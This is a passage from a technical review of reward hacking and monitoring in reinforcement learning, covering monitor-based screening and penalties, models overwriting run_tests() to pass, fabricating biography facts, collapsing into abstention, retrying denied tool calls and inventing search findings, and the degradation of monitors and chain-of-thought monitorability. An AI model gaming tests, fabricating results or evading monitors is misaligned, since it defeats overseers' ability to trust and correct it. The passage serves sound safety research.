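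Whether the screened hack counts as inert depends on what would have happened without it. If the group had contained only three answers, the update would have been the same, and the hack would be inert. But a training run usually draws a fixed number of answers, so the model would have written another answer instead. A third wrong answer would have given the solution +0.75, and a second solution would have given each of the two +0.5.

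Real monitors also miss some hacks. If a monitor misses one hack in ten, the missed hack gets an advantage of +0.5 under either treatment. With screening, the average advantage of hacking is 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05, so training still reinforces hacking, though slowly. With the penalty, the average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.85.

False flags, however, are a reason to screen episodes rather than penalise them. Suppose a group has one honest solution and three wrong answers, and the monitor flags the solution. Screening discards a good example. The penalty changes the solution's advantage from +0.75 to −0.75 and gives each wrong answer +0.25, so training favours the wrong answers over the honest solution.

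### Perfect labels and four failed runs

With perfect labels, screening could never raise the hack's logit in this small model. A neural network is less predictable because its answers share parameters. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested both treatments on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They used GRPO, with 16 answers to each of 16 prompts per step, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

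The main task was a set of medium and hard programming problems, and the model could solve about 20% of them at the start. Passing all the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model's code defined a function with that name, that function replaced the real tests. Nobody told the model about this loophole or trained it to look for one, yet without a monitor the model ended up exploiting it in all ten runs.

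The experimenters could run the real tests separately, so they knew which answers were hacks. They used these perfect labels to screen out every hack, but hacking still broke out in 4 of the 10 seeds.

Wong and colleagues trace this to their definition of a hack, which requires that the model overwrite the tests and also fail to solve the problem. The training data therefore still included failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that also overwrote them, and training continued to promote both. The correct solutions probably reinforced overwriting more, because they earned the full 3.5 points, while a failed attempt that compiled earned only 0.5, like any other wrong answer. Once a model habitually overwrites the tests, it produces a hack whenever it gets a problem wrong.

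Rewarding permitted episodes also reinforces forbidden ones because they share parameters, just as a penalty spread from the corridor to the staircase. Screening out flagged episodes is therefore not enough to prevent the hack, even with perfect labels, if harmless episodes contain its first half.

One remedy is to screen more widely. Wong and colleagues tried this in a medical chat task where half of the patients' questions suggested a wrong diagnosis. The model received 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for giving the wrong diagnosis the patient suggested, and it learned to agree with patients. The monitor was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With a lower threshold, it flagged 75% of the hacks in a test set but also 48% of the other answers. Screening with this probe and using easier questions cut hacking by 22.4 percentage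 points compared with no monitor, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by only 1.2 points. That false-positive rate would be very poor for a gate on live actions but was tolerable for a filter on training data.

The same recipe had little effect in a task where the model wrote short biographies. The reward gave too much credit for detail, so the model learned to invent facts. The probe detected only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, and the improved version reduced hacking by 9 points. Screening was slightly worse than a penalty in this task.

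### A filter that kept every hack

Developers also screen data before reinforcement learning begins, when they choose examples for a model to imitate. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when this screening uses the same flawed test as the reward.

The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and the test is in another. The model can edit both files. A *proxy reward* records whether the test passes, and a *true reward*, which the model never receives, records whether the arithmetic is right. An episode counts as a hack if the test passes but the arithmetic is not right.

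The experimenters collected about 16,000 answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. As is common practice, they kept only the 15,599 answers that passed the test. This removed the honest failures but kept every hack, meaning an answer that passed by cheating. About 1.2% of the answers they kept, roughly 190, were hacks.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning with the proxy reward, only two learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B did not hack when trained this way, but when they imitated the filtered answers before reinforcement learning, they hacked in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same preparation, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

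Removing some of the hacks helps some models more than others. Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of imitation examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20% hacks, both reached roughly 45–52%. Llama 3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% at all three shares, though it took longer when the share was lower.

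Dropping an example from imitation data usually affects training about as little as any change can, because there is no group mean to shift and each remaining example still teaches the same answer. But if the filter misses a hack, the model learns to copy it as a correct answer. The model can also pick up a specific way of hacking. The Qwen2.5-7B model almost always hacked by changing the test file, while a smaller model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

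Khalifa and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models took longer than the others to exploit the loophole, but that even they eventually did so when there were no explicit penalties. But a penalty would need to be based on better information than this filter had, because one triggered by a failed test would have missed all 190 hacks and penalised only the honest failures.

### How large a penalty has to be

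In the programming task, the model was solving about 35% of the problems when it started hacking. An honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average, and a successful hack earned 3.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of hacks and 90% of honest attempts, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Wong and colleagues use these figures to explain why such a monitor can work.

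The calculation extends to other cases. If the model solves a share s of the problems and the monitor is right with probability a, a hack earns less than an honest attempt when

a > 1 − s/2.

The monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time at a solve rate of 35%, 90% at 20%, and 75.5% at 49%. It can therefore be less accurate when the problems are easier. Easier problems also helped without a monitor. When the model could initially solve 49% of the training set, only 60% of runs learned to hack, and those that did began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference.

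A penalty can also be too small to work, even if the monitor catches every hack. With a penalty half the usual size, a caught hack still earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, more than an honest attempt. Such light penalties failed to stop hacking in the experiments.

With the realistic monitors, too, a hack was initially worth more than an honest attempt. On test data, the standard probe caught 51% of hacks and falsely flagged about 10% of other answers, which makes a hack worth about 1.97 points and an honest attempt 1.26. The other monitor, a *judge*, was a larger language model that scores the written answer. It caught 67% of hacks with 3.5% false flags, which makes the two almost equal, with a hack worth 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45. Most runs with either penalty ended in hacking.

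Better judges produced better results. In the biography task, Wong and colleagues used easier subjects and penalised episodes flagged by a stronger judge with a lower threshold. This cut hacking by 86.2 points. The share of true claims rose from 11% without a monitor to 32%, still below the 49% the model reached when the reward had no loophole.

In the programming task, doubling the penalty and scaling it to the probe's score meant that nearly every answer lost some reward. Under this penalty, 40% of the runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that returned its input. The average penalty was by then nearly as large as the reward for a correct solution, so the model had little to gain from solving the task.

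### A model that learns never to answer

A penalty lowers the probability of one response and so raises the probability of others. If declining to answer carries no penalty, the model can end up declining everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse a scoring rule that people recommend for reducing hallucination. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining scores 0.

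If a model has a probability q of being right, answering is worth q − λ(1 − q). This is positive when q > λ/(1 + λ), so with λ = 4.5 a rational model answers only when it has at least an 82% chance of being right.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 60% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.45 per question on the first half and −1.2 on the second. Across all questions, answering everything averages −0.375, abstaining from everything earns 0, and answering only the first half averages 0.225. The rule is meant to make the model answer only the first half, but training can produce a model that always abstains.

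The model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a learned score and σ is the logistic function. If each question had its own v, training would find the right policy. But the questions share the network's parameters, so losses on the 60% questions also lower v for the 90% questions.

As answers become rarer, the model gets less and less opportunity to recover. Every reward update to v contains the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour and ought to pull it back. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor:

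pull = β σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) (v₀ − v),

where v₀ is the original score and β sets the strength. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the pull at an answer rate of 1% is about an eighth of the pull at 50%, even though v has moved more than three times as far.

The training reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops responding, so a developer watching the reward would think the model was improving.

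Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also cancel the effect of λ. In a group of 16 with 15 abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√15 (about −3.9), whether λ is 1 or 100. A lone correct answer gets +3.9. When answers are this rare, training behaves as if λ were 1, and the threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%. In the example, training would then encourage the model to answer the 60% questions as well as the 90% ones.

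In this analysis, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited internal signal, and abstaining is a choice the model makes during training. The proofs don't fully cover ordinary language models. In experiments, though, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but later recovered.

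Che and colleagues propose to take the choice to abstain out of training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence c. It earns a reward for being correct and a further score of

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score is highest when c equals q. Its slope is 2(q − c), so a model that reports zero confidence on a 90% question still gets a strong push upwards, of 1.8. In deployment, a fixed threshold on c decides whether the user sees the answer. In their language-model experiments, this raised accuracy and calibration as well as the share of questions answered.

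An agent faces much the same rule if it earns 1 for a finished task, loses λ for each refused tool call and gets 0 for doing nothing. If the gate refuses often enough that acting loses points on average, the agent could learn to propose nothing, and its falling refusal count would look like good behaviour. This extension to agents is untested, but the same repair carries over. The agent is trained to predict whether the gate will refuse, and a threshold that training doesn't change determines when it holds back. The agent then still learns from refusals without being rewarded for being idle. The separate output that learned to predict a mask in Craftax worked on a similar principle.

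### Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training

Screening and penalties both use the monitor's verdict to decide what the model learns. The main argument for keeping verdicts out of training altogether is that training on them can make that monitor, and others like it, less informative, whether or not the verdicts are correct.

A developer can no longer tell from a falling number of flags alone whether hacking has fallen. Suppose 20% of answers are hacks, and a monitor initially catches 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of honest answers. It flags 22% of all answers. After some training, it flags 7%. If the monitor is as good as before, hacking has fallen to about 2%. But if it now catches only 15% of hacks, hacking is still at 20%. Langlois and Everitt's argument for agents that ignore their overseer has the same basis, since a proposal is good evidence only if earlier verdicts haven't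 shaped it.

Testing a monitor before training isn't enough to show how well it will work during training. Wong and colleagues also trained against artificial monitors that made random mistakes. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or outperformed the probe and the judge, even where the real monitor had been at least as accurate before training. Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe, because screening gives the model less information about the probe's verdicts.

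If verdicts are kept out of training, however, hacks are still rewarded, and in the programming task this led to hacking in every run. The approach makes sense only if someone acts on the flags in another way, by stopping the run, closing the loophole and going back to an earlier version of the model. This is slow, but it removes the cause and avoids having to choose a penalty. Wong and colleagues conclude that better monitoring can't replace careful task design, and none of their interventions fully stopped hacking without affecting performance.

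Under OpenAI's guidelines, whether a monitor's verdict may affect training depends on what the monitor reads. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that graders should penalise attempts to hack the training environment, but that the automated graders should not see the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Judgements of the model's actions may therefore change its weights, while monitors that don't set the reward can still use its reasoning as evidence.

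This separation is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. One accident without clear damage is mild evidence that the rule has some margin for error, but it does not justify dropping the rule.

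The rule also does not guarantee that reasoning will stay informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what their chain of thought contains, and that better base models can do more without a chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but they suggest monitoring will become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates this during training as well as before deployment.

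A developer who penalises hacks therefore needs a way to count them that never affects the reward. In the programming task, the developer could run the real tests on a random sample of answers, whether or not the monitor had flagged them. Where no such test exists, people would have to read the sample. If they find a hack, they should not add it to the penalties, because that would make the next sample a less reliable measure of hacking.

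## Denied tool calls that stay in an agent's working context

A denied tool call can change what an agent does even if nobody trains on the denial. As in the MAS-Lab example, the software does not run the call and puts a message where the tool's output would have gone. The model reads that message before its next step, so it may choose differently even though its weights are the same.

The main argument for letting the denial message affect what the agent does next is that the agent can often fix what was wrong. If it tried to issue a refund without the customer's consent, it can ask for consent and try again. This kind of recovery requires no change to the weights, the stored memory or the gate's rules.

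### Bare and explained denials

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recover more often when they learn why the gate denied a call. Its gate checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The rules require, for example, that a customer has logged in, owns the order and has confirmed the change.

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, were tested on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a phone company. Each model attempted every task once without a gate, once with bare denials and once with explained denials. An agent that received a bare denial learned only that the call had not run. An explained denial also included the rules the call had failed, the supporting evidence and a plain-language hint, such as asking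 the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | Bare denial | Explained denial | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 | none given |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 | none given |
| Denied actions later carried out with the requirement met | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) | 0.02 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% | 0.13 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the rise in the recovery rate is statistically significant, but the rise in completed tasks is not. Sankar and colleagues report no significance test for the fall in blocked calls.

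Agents repeated a denied call and were denied again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of explained ones. But fewer repeats account for less than half of the fall in blocked calls. Bare denials led to 1.59 blocked calls per denied action. At that rate, the 526 denied actions in the condition with explanations would have produced about 834 blocked calls, so 149 of the 264 fewer calls come from agents attempting fewer forbidden actions. They may have applied a rule from one denial to later calls. The difference could also be chance, because each model attempted each task only once and the simulated customer did not always behave the same way.

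The gate itself lowered task completion from 72.7% to 68.9% with bare denials (p = 0.007) and to 70.9% with explained denials (p = 0.21). Only the first drop is significant. The direct comparison between the two kinds of denial is not significant (p = 0.13), so it does not establish that explanations prevent the drop.

Recoveries also account for only part of the gain. Agents completed 28 more tasks with explanations than without, but episodes in which an agent recovered a denied action account for only 10 of these (35 completed with explanations and 25 without). The other 18 must come from chance or from some other effect of the explanations, such as leading agents to avoid forbidden calls.

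The largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2% when denials came with explanations (p = 0.16), while the other four models gained between 2.2 and 5.8 points. The largest model completed 43 tasks with bare denials but not with explanations. In 35 of them, the agent in the explanation condition never received a denial, so an explanation cannot have caused the failure. This is a good reason to be careful with the smaller gains of the other models too.

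Explaining a denial doesn't help when the gate's rule is wrong. Two rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 164 calls, which were false blocks by the benchmark's standard. Nearly all of these came from a rule that let an agent modify each retail order only once. An agent that needed to make a second change could not satisfy this rule, however clearly the denial described it. The gate lowered success mostly on retail tasks, where the success rate was 7.9 points lower than without a gate even when agents received explanations.

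### Trying again at the same closed door

Coding agents often receive denials without an explanation. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 89 programming tasks on computers with different levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the agents could reach only approved network addresses, write only to certain folders and use no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they discovered them through ordinary operating-system errors, which are less informative than a message from a gate.

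About a third of the runs with complete records (675 of 2,051) had at least one denial. Runs with any network denials had 10.5 on average. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. The most extreme case had 86 repeat attempts on a single destination.

These numbers overstate how often the models chose to persist. Package installers, for instance, retry failed connections automatically, and the records don't distinguish these retries from deliberate ones. Denials that looked final, such as a read-only file system error, led to no repeat attempts. This suggests that agents respond to how permanent a denial appears, though automatic retries may account for much of the difference.

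Agents rarely gave up after a denial. On the 82 tasks still solvable at the strictest level, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that stopped early hardly changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Even successful runs used 26% more tokens than the same agent's successful runs on the same task without restrictions.

Most of this extra work probably comes from the restrictions, which would have been there even if the agent had never run into them. It therefore doesn't count as an effect of the denials under the comparison of histories that defines inertness. The repeated attempts are a different problem. They show that an agent can make the same request again while the earlier denial is still in its context.

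### Models that ignore a tool's refusal

The recovery argument assumes that a model will act on what it reads, and some models barely do. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied this with 557 questions whose answers they had removed from a search index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. An ordinary search tool would still return its closest matches, but their tool could report that it had found no reliable results. The agent could then search again, answer anyway or say that it did not know.

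This kind of refusal means "nothing found" rather than "not permitted", so the experiment tests whether a tool's message changes a model's behaviour, not whether the model obeys a prohibition. The table shows how often six of the models answered "unknown" or an equivalent, averaged over the two sets of questions. In the third column, the refusal also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". In the last column, the tool worked normally, but the model had standing instructions to answer "unknown" if the results did not support an answer.

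| Model | Ordinary results | Refusal with explanation | Refusal with explanation and suggestion | Ordinary results, standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | not tested |

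For the three models that responded, most of the effect came from the refusal itself. A bare refusal code led them to answer "unknown" 79.5% of the time, and adding an explanation raised this only to 83.7%. A warning that left the irrelevant passages in place had almost no effect. The explanation added little because there was usually nothing for the agent to fix, whereas in the customer-service tasks the agent could use an explanation to work out what to do next.

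More capable models were not more responsive to refusals. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered from memory after a refusal. They were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 43%. They were not disobeying the refusal, since it had not told them to rely only on the search results, but it did not reliably prevent unsupported answers. Standing instructions worked better than refusals for these two models, while refusals worked better for Haiku and the Qwen models.

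Earlier developers had trained Search-R1 to search, rewarding it for matching the correct answer but not for saying "unknown". This training gave the model little incentive to act on a refusal, however clearly worded. After refusals, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

A model that changes its behavior after a tool refuses a call will also do so when the refusal is a mistake. In one test, another language model decided when the search tool should refuse, and it wrongly refused on 34% of the answerable questions Qwen3-32B received from one dataset. Accuracy on those questions fell from 32% to 24%. Qwen3-8B met a similar rate of false refusals on the same dataset, but its accuracy fell by only one percentage point, so the loss depends partly on which model receives the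 refusals.

Developers therefore have to test how each model responds to a denial and can't assume that it will discourage the model. They also can't use the denial message as a substitute for the gate. If a denied call never runs, Opus 5.5 can ignore the message without doing harm, but a warning attached to a call that does run gives much less protection.

### When a verdict is enough

Explanations seem to matter less when the gate can improve the result just by choosing which changes to keep. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups by simulated users. In each of six rounds, the agent proposed a change, and the gate kept it only if sign-ups rose. Otherwise the software restored the previous version and told the agent that the gate had rejected the change.

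The site went from about 33 sign-ups to an average of 113.0 when the agent received both a verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" and the sign-up figures, and to 110.0 when it received only the verdict. Each average comes from three runs, which ranged from 92 to 130 with the figures and from 104 to 122 without them. Park and Choi do not claim that the figures had no effect, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in three runs.

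The agent's proposals were also about equally good in both conditions. When it saw the figures, 56% of its changes failed to increase sign-ups, compared with 50% when it saw only the verdict. The site improved because the gate kept the good changes and discarded the rest, which would work even if the agent learned nothing from a rejection. This kind of filtering can't complete a customer's refund, because the agent has to make an acceptable call itself. The sign-up figures also differ from an explained denial, because they show how much a change helped or hurt but not what the agent should do about it.

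Another version of the experiment shows the danger of explanations from a gate that makes mistakes. A stronger language model made the gate's decisions instead, and the software passed the model's reasons back to the agent. The model could read the site and the proposed change but could not see the sign-up figures. It rejected 37.5% of the changes that would have increased sign-ups and accepted 40% of those that did not. In one case, it suspected from indirect evidence that a rewrite had broken some links, but the rewrite would have increased sign-ups by about 15. These runs ended with an average of 86.7.

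An agent loses one action when its tool call is wrongly blocked without explanation. If it reads a convincing but mistaken reason for the block, it may avoid similar actions for the rest of the task. Park and Choi did not measure this effect separately, but their judge's reasons were plausible enough that an agent would have had little basis for doubting them.

### Telling the agent what kind of denial it is

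A denial that states its reason lets an agent meet a missing requirement, but it also reveals part of the gate's rule, so some designs return only a generic error.

Sankar and colleagues limit this risk by having the gate check trusted facts itself. It reads the owner of an order from the shop's database, and it accepts a customer's confirmation only once and only for the exact action confirmed. An agent that learns the rule therefore can't satisfy it just by claiming that the customer agreed. This protection depends on those facts being correct, and in the experiments, another model that simulated the confirmation screen sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent.

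They also used a language model as a judge to check the calls that the gate allowed for violations of the benchmark's policy. It flagged 5.6% of episodes with bare denials and 6.5% of those with explained denials. The difference was not significant (p = 0.30), so there is no clear sign that the agents exploited the explanations. But the judge was one of the models under test and made many mistakes, and the experiment was not designed to find agents that were trying to deceive the gate.

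A *typed rejection receipt* gives more information than a generic error but less than a full explanation. It contains a machine-readable category for the denial, such as "approval missing" or "information out of date", and may include conditions for asking again. The agent can then tell whether another attempt makes sense without seeing the whole rule.

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) uses receipts to control when a refused request may return. In its example, an AI planner asks to put a mobile-network cell to sleep because few people are using it. While the gate gathers evidence, another planner changes the settings of overlapping resources. The approval no longer matches the state of the network, so the gate refuses to release the command. The gate will evaluate the request again only after progress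 of a kind the receipt defines, and only up to a fixed number of retries.

Resending the same request can be the right response to a denial of this kind. In an emulated radio network, Liu and colleagues had a controller resend a command immediately after it was refused for a version mismatch. The share of commands that arrived on time rose from 77.3% to 89.9%, though the controller also sent some extra commands. The controller followed a script, so this result shows that a well-chosen retry can help, but not that a language model would choose one. In separate offline tests, every request ended within its retry budget.

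The denials in the customer-service tasks show how useful a few categories could be. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 of them by what it would have taken to fix the call:

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool that belongs to the agent | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already complete | 191 |
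| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the rules forbid the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, about a fifth of the total, the agent should have stopped trying. A bare denial looks the same in all six categories. The agent could tell whether to ask the customer, change the call or move on from a receipt that named only the category, which would reveal much less than the text of the rule. Another category could cover failures of the gate itself. The gate stopped 1,702 calls across both conditions, 72 of them because of faults in the surrounding software, and an agent that mistakes such a fault for a prohibition may abandon an acceptable action.

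The gate could also suggest a corrected call. For 88 of the 252 denials that needed different values, a search program found a change that the rules allowed, typically in about two milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran only after the experiments, so they did not test whether agents would accept the suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own. Agents completed 16 of those 22 tasks and 7 of the other 66.

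### Whether the policy has changed

A denial that affects only the current task may not seem to change the policy, because the model's weights already determined how it would respond to a denial. Similarly, a driver who turns back at a closed road has not changed how she drives.

A denied tool call can change an agent's effective policy, but only while the denial stays in its context. Suppose a customer wants two refunds. The gate denies the first because the customer has not confirmed it, and the agent, having read the explanation, asks for confirmation before attempting the second. If it had never attempted the first refund, it might have attempted the second without asking. The customer's request and the shop's records for the second refund are the same in both cases, so any difference in how the agent acts comes from the denial.

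Mistakes by the gate are easier to tolerate when denials stay only in the working context. A false block may mislead the agent while it serves one customer, but no trace of it remains when the agent serves the next. A developer can reasonably let denials take effect within a task without reviewing them first, which would be much riskier if the denials changed the weights or the rules.

Leaving denied calls in an agent's context makes blocked calls harder to interpret, which was Langlois and Everitt's reason for preferring agents that ignore the gate. The fall from 983 to 719 blocked calls is not evidence that the models had become safer, since their weights were identical in both conditions. To see what a model would do without the influence of denials, a developer can look at its behaviour up to the first denial in each task.

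The limit to one task also depends on how the developer defines a task. Park and Choi propose a system for open-ended goals in which a rejection goes into a file that the agent must read at the start of its next session. They based the design on a six-week deployment. Each session has a fresh context, but a rejection from the first week could still shape decisions in the sixth, because the goal is the same. For an agent like this, "until the task ends" hardly limits how long a denial lasts. The developer would have to decide when a denial expires, for example when the missing approval arrives or the outdated information is replaced. The same is true if the software saves denials to a memory that the agent uses in other tasks.

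## Decision logs that keep refused proposals out of the rules in force

Auditors and the people who correct false blocks need a record of what a gate refused. That record is often stored near the gate's rules, sometimes in the same database, so a designer has to decide whether it should be allowed to affect them. Several recent designs record every refusal without letting any of them change the rules.

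### A store that keeps the verdict and drops the attempt

*Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a database for facts that AI agents write, such as which district a household belongs to. The rules for writing to it are facts in the same database, so only the way the software handles a write separates refused proposals from rules.

When an agent proposes a write, Quipu marks a point it can return to and stages the new facts. It then checks the rules against the database as it would look after the write, because some writes break a rule only in combination with others. If the check fails, Quipu returns to the marked point, which removes the staged facts. It then saves the verdict in a separate transaction, because undoing the write would also erase a verdict saved with it.

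The verdict records the rule, the target, the outcome, the writer and anyone who delegated authority to the writer. It also includes a fingerprint of the evidence and a digital signature. A guard prevents rules about verdicts from blocking the records of their own denials.

A refusal can change a later outcome if the rule requires approval. The refused write is not saved, but the refusal creates a request for a person's decision, which is. If the person approves, the agent's next attempt succeeds. The approval applies only to the same evidence and leaves the rule unchanged, and a request that expires counts as refused.

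### Replaying 56 decisions

Brown tested Quipu with scripted writers that made 100 clean writes and attempted six with planted defects. All six defects ended up in the database with the gates off, and none did with the gates on. Partway through, the script amended one of the rules.

Afterwards, a program replayed the 56 recorded decisions. Quipu still had the facts and the rule version from the time of each of the 50 acceptances, and the replay gave the same verdict for all 50. All 50 would have failed under the amended rule, so an auditor who had only the current rules would have concluded that the gate had made 50 mistakes.

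For the six denials, the program could confirm only which rules were in force, not whether the verdicts were right, because the refused facts were gone. Suppose a rule allows each household one placement, and a bug makes the gate refuse some households that have none. The log would contain the correct rule, a valid signature and a denial. A reviewer checking refusals most needs to find false blocks like these, but could not identify them from the log alone.

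Brown points out that the writer's own trace can include the attempted change. An auditor with both records could repeat the check, but would be relying on evidence from the party the gate refused. In an earlier version of Quipu, undoing a write also erased the name of whoever had attempted it. Brown found this while running an outside benchmark and added the writer's identity to the signed verdict.

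Replay also fails if the gate enforces a rule that is not in the store. Brown audited five decisions from a working code-analysis tool and found that the tool had enforced a limit from a local settings file. The remedy was to add the limit to the store or stop enforcing it.

### What the formal models guarantee

McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, keeps the whole refused proposal. In this model a program cannot act directly. It produces an *intent*, a piece of data that describes an action, and a gate rules on the intent. The state of the system has three parts: the running program, the policy set P and a ledger L. If r is the new record, the three possible verdicts have these effects:

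| Verdict | What the program receives | Policy set | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | the result of the action | P | L + r |
| Deny | "denied" | P | L + r |
| Escalate | nothing yet; it is suspended | P | L + r |

McCann proves that every request adds exactly one record and that no action happens without an "allow" verdict. The rules, P, stay the same in all three cases. Even an allowed intent cannot change them, so any amendment has to come from outside the model.

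Because each record includes the intent, people can test a new policy on old proposals, including refused ones. This works for individual decisions, but testing a whole sequence assumes that the program would have made the same proposals under the new policy. If it had received a result instead of "denied", it might have proposed something else next.

The gate in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, as mentioned earlier, has a state that only allowed requests change. If S is that state and E is the effect of a request, the next state is

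S′ = E(S, request) if the gate allows the request, and S′ = S if it denies it.

Suppose a team has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. The gate denies a request for 3 credits, so the total stays at 9 and the gate can still approve a later request for 1 credit. If denied requests counted as spending, anyone could use up the team's budget by submitting requests that the gate denies.

The paper's main theorem extends this to many agents acting at once. The outcomes are the same as if the requests had arrived one at a time, in some order, and the gate had checked each against the state left by earlier allowed requests. The theorem assumes that all changes to this state go through the gate, and that the services behind the gate declare everything their rules and effects depend on. In a test with 256 competing requests, the system allowed 50 and denied 206. A version that checked the budget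 without coordinating the requests allowed about 79.

Pending requests are an exception in practice, because the system can reserve part of a budget while a person considers a request. If the person refuses, the budget becomes available again, but other agents had less to spend in the meantime.

*Authority at Commit Time* distinguishes two kinds of refusal. The service refuses a *stale* proposal, whatever its merits, because it rests on a rule, fact or software component that changed while the agent was working. The agent must then discard the attempt, load the current state, restart from an approved checkpoint and submit a new attempt. If a proposal is up to date but fails the check itself, the agent must rework it, stop or ask someone with more authority. In both cases the service records the refusal and does not carry out the action. The refusal adds to the agent's outstanding work but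 does not change the rules.

This reject-and-rerun procedure limits how much work a refusal undoes. In three test runs, a tax standard changed while agents were approving a supplier. They repeated the tax check under the new standard, and the completed legal check remained valid.

Related designs also keep rejected proposals separate from the accepted state. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) describes a formal machine with a "state-preserving Reject", meaning that a rejection leaves the machine's state unchanged. In *StateRAG* (2026), a design for systems that retrieve documents in several steps, a rejected proposal does not overwrite the accepted state and goes back as feedback to the component that made it.

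### The agent's own memory

None of these guarantees covers what the agent itself retains:

| Design | What a refusal adds | What it leaves unchanged | What happens on the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | a signed verdict, sometimes a request for approval | facts and rules | the agent reads the reason and may retry |
| McCann | a record that includes the proposal | the policy set | the program receives "denied" |
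| *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* | a record | the state the rules consult | the model treats agents as untrusted callers |
| *Authority at Commit Time* | a verdict, sometimes an obligation to rework | the rules | the agent must discard a stale attempt |

The last design comes closest, since it includes an instruction for the agent to drop its stale work. But its safety does not depend on the agent complying, because the service also checks the next attempt.

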